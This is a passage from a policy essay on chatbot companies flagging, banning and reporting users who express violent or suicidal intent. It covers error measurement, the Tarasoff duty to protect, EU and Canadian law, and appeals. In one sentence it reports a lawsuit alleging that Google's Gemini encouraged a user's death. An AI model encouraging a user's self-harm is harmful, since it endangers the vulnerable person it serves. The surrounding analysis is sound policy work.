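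Other events may explain some of the drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to these articles shortly before the revelations, so views might have fallen anyway. People may also react differently to a company that promises to report only imminent threats than to a government that secretly collects data on everyone. On the other hand, a user who confides in a chatbot about suicide reveals much more than someone who reads about the Taliban.

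Scaring even a small share of users away from discussing suicide could lead to deaths. In the earlier example, 1.35 million of the chatbot's 900 million users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that 1% of them, or 13,500 people, stopped discussing it because they feared the police, and that the conversations would have saved one in 5,000 of them. About three people would die as a result, which could cancel the benefit of preventing a typical murder. Stopping could also save lives, because chatbots may make some crises worse. The Gavalas lawsuit, for example, alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged Gavalas's death. A company therefore needs to know how many people stop talking to its chatbot and what happens to them.

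A company could measure the chilling effect by announcing a new referral policy in some countries a few months before others and comparing how often users in each group start conversations about self-harm or violent thoughts. Surveys can collect users' reasons, but users who say they would stop confiding in a chatbot may not do so.

False alarms also take up police time. Diab expects a legal duty to report threats to make companies report ambiguous cases to protect themselves, leaving the police to find the missing context. If each report takes ten hours, OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 took about 2,000 hours, which is easily manageable for police forces in many countries. Reporting all 900,000 false flags in the earlier example would take nine million hours, some of which officers would otherwise have spent on people already known to be violent.

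Finally, dangerous users may move to another service, as Van Rootselaar said she would. If half the attackers whom an intervention would have stopped find the same help elsewhere, *e* falls by half and the threshold roughly doubles. Harmless users can switch too, which lowers *C*, but someone planning a murder probably has a stronger reason to switch.

### Why the errors are hard to count

An attack that a company prevents looks exactly like a false alarm. Suppose police visit 100 flagged people, 20 of whom would otherwise have attacked someone, and the visits stop half of those attacks. Ten people attack anyway, so the flags seem to have been right 10% of the time, when their true precision was 20%. In general,

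apparent precision = true precision × (1 − *e*)

If an intervention prevented every attack, every flag would look like a false positive. The formula could correct the figure if the company knew *e*, but to learn *e* it would have to know how many of the flagged people would have attacked without the intervention.

False negatives are just as hard to count. Companies rarely follow up people they never flagged, and usually learn about a missed attacker only when the person's name appears in the news. They never hear about most suicides, because families may not know that the person used a chatbot. A company that counts only the cases it hears about will overestimate its sensitivity.

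Checking a random sample of unflagged users helps only with common dangers. If reviewers read the chats of 100,000 such users and found no one planning an attack, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, or 27,000 people among 900 million users.

Experiments can show whether mild interventions work. A company could take users whose risk is close to the threshold, show a random half of them a clarifying question, and compare how many in each group make a clearly harmful request within a month. If the question reduced that share from 10% to 8%, the company would need about 3,200 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Attacks are too rare to study this way. If one flagged user in 11,000 would attack and an intervention halved that rate, each group would need more than 500,000 people, so the experiment would require more flagged users than the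 imaginary chatbot has. It would also be wrong to leave someone with a credible plan alone for the sake of an experiment.

Companies can also record shadow flags, which the software sets without anyone acting on them. These are most useful for testing a lower threshold before adopting it, because reviewers can see which additional users would be flagged. Staff would have to step in if they came across an explicit plan, so the most dangerous users would drop out of the test. This would make the flags look less accurate than they are, so the company should report the removed cases separately.

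Auditing bans that nobody appealed can correct another bias. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users, of whom 500 appeal and 200 succeed. The successful appeals suggest an error rate of 2%. But if independent reviewers examine a random 400 of the 9,500 unappealed bans and find 20 mistakes, then about 475 of the 9,500 were probably mistakes, which raises the estimated error rate to nearly 7%. The audit only checks whether the company applied its rules correctly, and a user who broke the rule against threats may still have been harmless.

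### Figures a company should publish

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that transparency should be the starting point for regulation. He notes that Canada's minister of artificial intelligence had to meet OpenAI's executives to learn how its safety policies worked. Geist (2026) would require companies to disclose those policies in full, including the standards for taking a case beyond a flag or a ban. Publishing the exact phrases that trigger a flag would help people avoid detection, but counts and error rates would reveal little that an attacker could use. A company should publish at least these figures for each kind of harm, covering the same period:

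- how many users it monitored, how many it flagged, and how many received each intervention
- how many flags reviewers dismissed at each stage, and how often two reviewers disagreed when neither knew the other's verdict
- how many users appealed, how many succeeded and how long they waited, with an estimate of the errors among those who did not appeal
- how many referrals led police to find a credible plan, how many they judged groundless, and how many they never reported back on
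- how many users are known to have seriously harmed someone without being flagged, or after a reviewer dismissed the flag
- how many people received one wrong flag, two to five, or more than five, and how error rates differed by age group and language
- how many banned users came back on a new account, and how the number of conversations about self-harm changed after each new policy
- how many wrong interventions the company would accept for each right one, separately for cautious answers, bans and referrals

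## What do laws require of a company that foresees harm?

American law lets a company warn the police about a dangerous user but generally doesn't require it to. The European Union requires some companies to report suspected threats to life, and Canada is considering a chatbot bill that leaves rules on police reports to be decided later. For decades, therapists in many US states have had a duty to protect their patients' potential victims. Their experience is the best available evidence of what might happen if lawmakers or courts extended such a duty to AI companies.

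### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, asked the campus police to help get Poddar committed. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

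Her parents sued, and the Supreme Court of California ruled on the case in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he concludes, or by the standards of his profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, he might have to warn the victim, tell the police or do something else. Moore had already told the police, so under this ruling a report to the police may not be enough. The court allowed the parents to pursue their claim but did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent.

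The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies had told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The judges replied that a therapist needed only ordinary professional skill, and that a mistake visible in hindsight did not prove negligence. They called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. The same court had recently required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. It saw no contradiction, because a warning does not confine anyone. That is a sensible reason to accept weaker evidence for a warning. However, a warning that brings armed police to a patient's door can do more harm than the judges seem to have considered.

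Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore and his colleagues had allegedly predicted the killing. He thought that holding therapists liable for violence they should have predicted but didn't would lead into a "wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice Clark, who dissented, wrote that far more patients make threats than carry them out, and that therapists who feared a lawsuit would warn or commit patients when in doubt. He expected patients to then stop confiding in them, and violence to increase as a result.

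Under Mosk's rule, a chatbot company would be liable only if its staff had concluded that a user was dangerous, so it could protect itself by never reaching a conclusion. The majority's rule would also make the company liable if competent reviewers would have seen the danger. But people who review chats have no established professional standards, so a jury would have to decide, after an attack, what they should have seen.

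### Did the duty save lives?

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that only permit it, and four that recognize no such duty. According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), California therapists have had only a duty to protect since 2013. They are immune from lawsuits if they warn the victim and the police, but they can choose another reasonable precaution if a warning might make the patient more dangerous.

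Few therapists seem to lose these cases. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appellate cases between 1985 and 2006, and only six of them were verdicts for the plaintiff. Laws that required a warning appeared to protect clinicians better than laws that permitted one, perhaps because a requirement makes it clear how to avoid liability. But appellate cases leave out private settlements, and therapists may have avoided many lawsuits by warning people unnecessarily.

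The main study of whether the duty saves lives suggests that it increases homicides. Because states adopted their laws in different years, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) could compare changes in homicide rates between states with and without a mandatory duty. It estimates that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. Homicide rates are usually given per 100,000 people, so this would mean about 40 additional killings a year in a state of ten million.

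An earlier version, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), describes how this could happen. Patients who know about the duty may hide their violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and therapists may turn away patients who seem risky. In one survey that Edwards cites, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. In a later survey, 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate these effects, because they wanted courts to overturn a rule that exposed them to lawsuits.

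An increase of 5% seems too large. Edwards cites research from the United Kingdom in which people with recent contact with mental-health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, a 5% increase would mean that the laws raised the number of killings by such patients by half. About half the states had adopted a rule by 1986, shortly before crack cocaine pushed up homicide rates in some states much more than in others, so part of that rise might look like an effect of the laws in a comparison between states. Edwards reports that the result persisted in several checks. The result is a good reason to doubt that the duty prevented many killings, but weaker evidence that it caused any.

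### Should AI companies have the same duty?

Lior thinks courts should consider a narrow version of the duty for AI companies. Lior thinks the duty would be easier to justify for them than for therapists, because a therapist who warns someone breaks a strict promise of confidentiality, while users of a general-purpose chatbot are promised less. Courts could also ask a familiar question, whether the company acted reasonably once it had enough warning, instead of deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product. Lior would start with conversations that the company's software has flagged, as OpenAI's had before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

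The argument about confidentiality is not very convincing. Weak legal protection for chats makes a reporting duty easier to impose but not fairer, because people still confide in chatbots and a police report can hurt them as much as it would hurt a patient. The argument from negligence law is better, since courts already judge whether hospitals, schools and employers responded reasonably to a known danger.

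Lior also discusses the main objections. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's reviewers may have no clinical training. A therapist sees relatively few patients, but a chatbot company has millions of users, many of whom use violent language without meaning it. Poddar's intended victim was easy to identify, but if a user writes angrily about "people", the company has no specific person to warn. In such cases, the duty to protect would in practice require the company to call the police.

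A broad duty might also encourage a company to monitor less, if it is liable only for what it knows. Lior expects that courts would not accept deliberate ignorance now that the dangers of chatbots are well known. But if courts punish ignorance, a company that must prove it looked hard enough will probably search more private conversations and report more doubtful cases. A legislature could avoid some of this by specifying what monitoring a company must do and protecting companies that do it properly, even if they miss someone.

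### What the law requires now

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what providers of electronic communication services may reveal about their customers' messages. The act's emergency exception lets a provider give messages to the authorities without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers chatbots, but if it doesn't, a company can report a user without violating it.

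New state laws mostly address danger to the user. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. Neither requires a report to the police. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, offers state legislatures a draft *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) that would stop companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant. Unless it included an exception for emergencies, the bill could prohibit many of the referrals OpenAI now makes to police.

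The European Union goes further in Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which applies to hosting services, meaning those that store information users provide. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has taken place or is "likely to take place." Suspicion is a lower standard than the imminent and credible risk that OpenAI requires for a referral. Social networks and cloud storage companies are clearly hosting services. A chatbot company also stores its users' messages, but its chatbot writes half of each conversation, and it is not settled whether the company counts as a hosting service.

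The duty applies only to what the company already knows. The act forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything and, according to its preamble, provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. A European host must report a threat it finds, but the act doesn't require it to search for threats or authorize it to build risk scores to identify them.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to it.

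Chatbot companies may fall outside this ban. A flag based on a written threat responds to something the user has done, so it uses more than a profile. If a reviewer then reads the conversation and weighs other evidence, the final assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can cover a private company that predicts crime for the police or because a law requires it to, but not one that screens customers to protect its own business and only incidentally assesses their risk of committing crimes. It would be harder to call that assessment incidental if the system were built to find future attackers and refer them to the police. If such a system flagged the job applicant for resembling earlier attackers, even though he has never mentioned violence, it would come close to what the ban was meant to prevent.

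### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. The bill has a separate division for chatbots, though news coverage has focused on its ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

Canada's Bill C-34, as published by Parliament, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously hurt someone else. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available to talk right away. Companies would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence or suicide, pose as human, or manipulate users into an emotional attachment that cuts them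 off from other people. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the commission could impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Fines for the most serious offences could reach 20 million dollars or 5%.

The duty to interrupt depends on what the user has already written, so it involves less forecasting than a referral. But a company could face a large penalty for failing to interrupt and probably none for interrupting needlessly, so it would have a reason to cut off people who are joking, writing fiction or describing how they felt years ago. Under the bill, social media companies need not take measures that unreasonably limit users' expression, but the bill's chatbot division has no such clause. A needless interruption does little harm if the user can close the message and continue,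 but the bill doesn't specify whether users can.

The bill requires companies to disclose their practices for contacting the police, but it does not require them to make contact. Each company must give the commission a digital safety plan that describes its criteria, "if any", for telling the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It must also state how many times it notified the police, which forces it notified and in what circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. However, another clause allows the government to issue regulations on what chatbots must do when users express violent intentions. That clause is probably broad enough for a future government to require police reports without Parliament passing a new law.

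The company must publish its plan, but the public version must leave out the circumstances of each report to the police, and so must any data the company gives to approved researchers. This protects investigations, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reports were reasonable. The bill doesn't require companies to find out how many of their reports the police considered groundless, so Canadians could learn that a company had reported 300 people without learning how many of them were harmless.

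Critics object to how much the government would decide later. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* objects that the bill leaves companies' contact with the police to future regulations. It also opposes a clause that forbids social media companies from telling users that their posts were reported to the police, because a government could abuse the clause to silence critics. That clause does not apply to chatbots, but the chatbot division gives reported users no right to be told. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety group, supports the bill but thinks its effectiveness depends on the details.

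Those details could take a long time to settle. The commission doesn't exist yet. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the cabinet must appoint members before the commission can begin, and that the commission must publish draft regulations for comment. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reports that a Conservative member of Parliament cited the government's estimate of 12 to 18 months or more. Meanwhile, companies would continue to set their own referral thresholds.

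Requiring companies to search chats and report what they find may also raise a constitutional problem. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill could affect. A company that chooses to report a user is acting privately, but a court might treat a search required by regulations as a search by the state.

MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on December 5 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left. The committee will consider amendments in the new year. The minister, Marc Miller, says he is open to them, and the government has the majority to accept or reject any of them.

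### Copying the rules for banks

A legislature that wanted companies to report dangerous users could copy the rules for banks. American banks must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report when a transaction above a certain amount looks like money laundering or another crime. They may not tell the customer, and the law protects them from lawsuits over the report. A bank can be fined for failing to report but rarely suffers for reporting too much, so many banks file reports mainly to protect themselves.

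The Treasury received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, the authorities followed up on 4% of reports. If that share applied to all 640,000, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

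The banks wanted lighter rules, and a missing follow-up doesn't prove that a report was useless. Investigators can search the reports years later, and American tax investigators say that most of the suspects they recommend for prosecution appear in at least one bank report. But that figure is closer to a measure of sensitivity than of precision, because it counts how many known suspects the system had recorded, and a system that reported every customer would have recorded them all.

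A searchable archive also suits money laundering better than violence. An old report can help trace a criminal's money, but a warning about an attack is useful only if someone reads it beforehand. The police might miss an urgent report among millions of doubtful ones. Harmless people in the archive would not know they were in it and could not correct it. Errors in this system therefore harm flagged users and the police, but not the company that made them.

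After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, New York similarly required mental-health clinicians to report patients "likely" to cause serious harm, so that the state could take away their guns or refuse them a license. The law put about 75,000 people in a database, according to the medical news site MDedge. Some of those entries may have prevented a shooting or a suicide, but the total doesn't show how many. Far more people were listed than would have shot anyone.

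### Sorting reports before the police see them

Another proposal would send reports first to an independent body, whose staff could include psychologists and threat-assessment specialists. They would pass only the serious cases to the police and direct others towards help. Suppose companies send the body 10,000 reports a year, 100 of which concern people who would otherwise attack someone. If the staff pass on 90% of the real dangers and 5% of the rest, the police receive 585 reports, of which 90 are correct. That is 15%, compared with 1% if the police received every report. The police never hear about roughly 9,400 harmless people, but they also never hear about ten who would attack, and every urgent case takes longer to reach an officer.

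These gains depend on the body rejecting reports. New York's law gave this role to county health officials, who had to approve each clinician's report before it went to the state. The New York Times reported in 2014 that officials had approved all but a few hundred of more than 41,000 reports, and some said they were rubber-stamping them. The officials had little time for each case and no way to examine the patient. An official may also be blamed for rejecting a report if the patient later kills someone, but is unlikely to be blamed for approving one.

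In the United States, the law could limit what such a body may read. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children forwards companies' reports of child abuse material, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the center counted as a government entity or agent when it opened a user's email without a warrant. A new body created by law might likewise be unable, without a warrant, to read more of a conversation than the company's own staff had read. It would then lack the context that would make its review worthwhile.

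An intermediary spares many harmless users a police visit, but more strangers read their chats. Users are better off if the company would otherwise have reported them to the police, and worse off if it would have left them alone. Companies might refer many more people from the second group if they expected the intermediary to screen them out. The law should therefore require companies to review cases properly before referring them, and limit how long the intermediary can keep the cases it rejects.

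### Between a crisis line and the police

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's framework, *Between 988 and 911* (the US numbers for a crisis line and emergency services), reserves referrals for specific and imminent threats. It would probably result in fewer police referrals of harmless people than the other proposals.

Its errors would fall more heavily on victims, because it would miss attackers who never mention a target or a date. For example, it might not have led to a report about Jesse Van Rootselaar. It also lets a company do nothing about the uncertain cases, which are much more common.

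The framework still seems the best starting point, because companies have not shown that they can identify vaguer threats accurately enough to justify a police visit. An intermediary could handle cases that worry reviewers but don't meet the standard for a referral. A mandatory system like the banks' would be hardest to justify, since it penalizes companies for missed reports but not for false ones.

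### Telling the user and giving reasons

A flagged person can't correct a mistake he doesn't know about. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services that remove content or suspend an account to tell the user why, including the facts behind the decision and whether software made it. A chatbot company could do the same for bans and paused accounts by identifying the messages that led to them, because a user told only that he "violated our policies" doesn't know what to dispute.

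Notifying a user immediately after a referral could warn an attacker or endanger a victim, but the company could delay the notice instead of withholding it forever. American law already lets the authorities delay notice of some demands for stored messages for 90 days at a time. Under a similar rule, a company would tell the user about a referral after 90 days unless a court found that the danger continued. The Canadian clause on social media reports sets no time limit, so a person could remain under suspicion indefinitely without being told.

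### Why human review can fail

Many laws and company policies rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. But people often defer to machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the scans correctly.

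| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. People who review flagged chats may be even more easily misled because, unlike radiologists, who eventually learn whether a patient had cancer, they rarely find out whether a user was dangerous.

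However, people don't always defer to software. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who answered calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Because of a technical fault, the county's software showed them some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information they could use to challenge the score.

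A company should therefore give its reviewers the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and ask for their judgment before showing them the software's score. It could also mix in test cases that experts have already found harmless. If reviewers clear 95% of these cases when they see no score but only 60% when the software rates the cases dangerous, the company can tell how much the score influences them. Reviewers also need enough time for each case and must be free to clear a user without being punished whenever a decision turns out badly.

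### Appeals, records and compensation

The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about an online platform's decision, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. A chatbot company should send each appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision and let the user add context, such as a chapter of the novel he was writing. It should also set a deadline for its answer.

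A successful appeal should remove the flag as well as restore the account. Otherwise the next reviewer may treat the old mistake as a reason for suspicion. The company should delete any safety note based on the flag, correct the data it used to train its classifier, and tell everyone who received the information that it was wrong. It can keep a small, separate record of the error for audits, without the user's name. Deletion is much harder after the company has reported a user to the police, because they have their own rules on keeping records and may keep them even for people they have cleared, as Irish police did. A law that requires companies to report users should also require the police to delete groundless reports after a fixed period.

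A wrongly referred person may still have paid a lawyer, lost a job or spent weeks in custody. Laws that encourage reporting usually protect anyone who reports in good faith, and with good reason, because a company that feared a lawsuit might not report a real plan. But this protection leaves the innocent person to bear the losses from a precaution that benefits everyone else.

A compensation fund could pay him without requiring proof that the company was careless. Companies would contribute for each referral that the police later judged groundless, which would give them a financial reason to check their evidence. At its recent rate, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. If 80% were groundless and each person received $10,000, the company would pay $6.4 million a year. That would be unlikely to stop OpenAI from reporting a credible threat, and $10,000 would matter a great deal to someone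 who had lost a month's wages.
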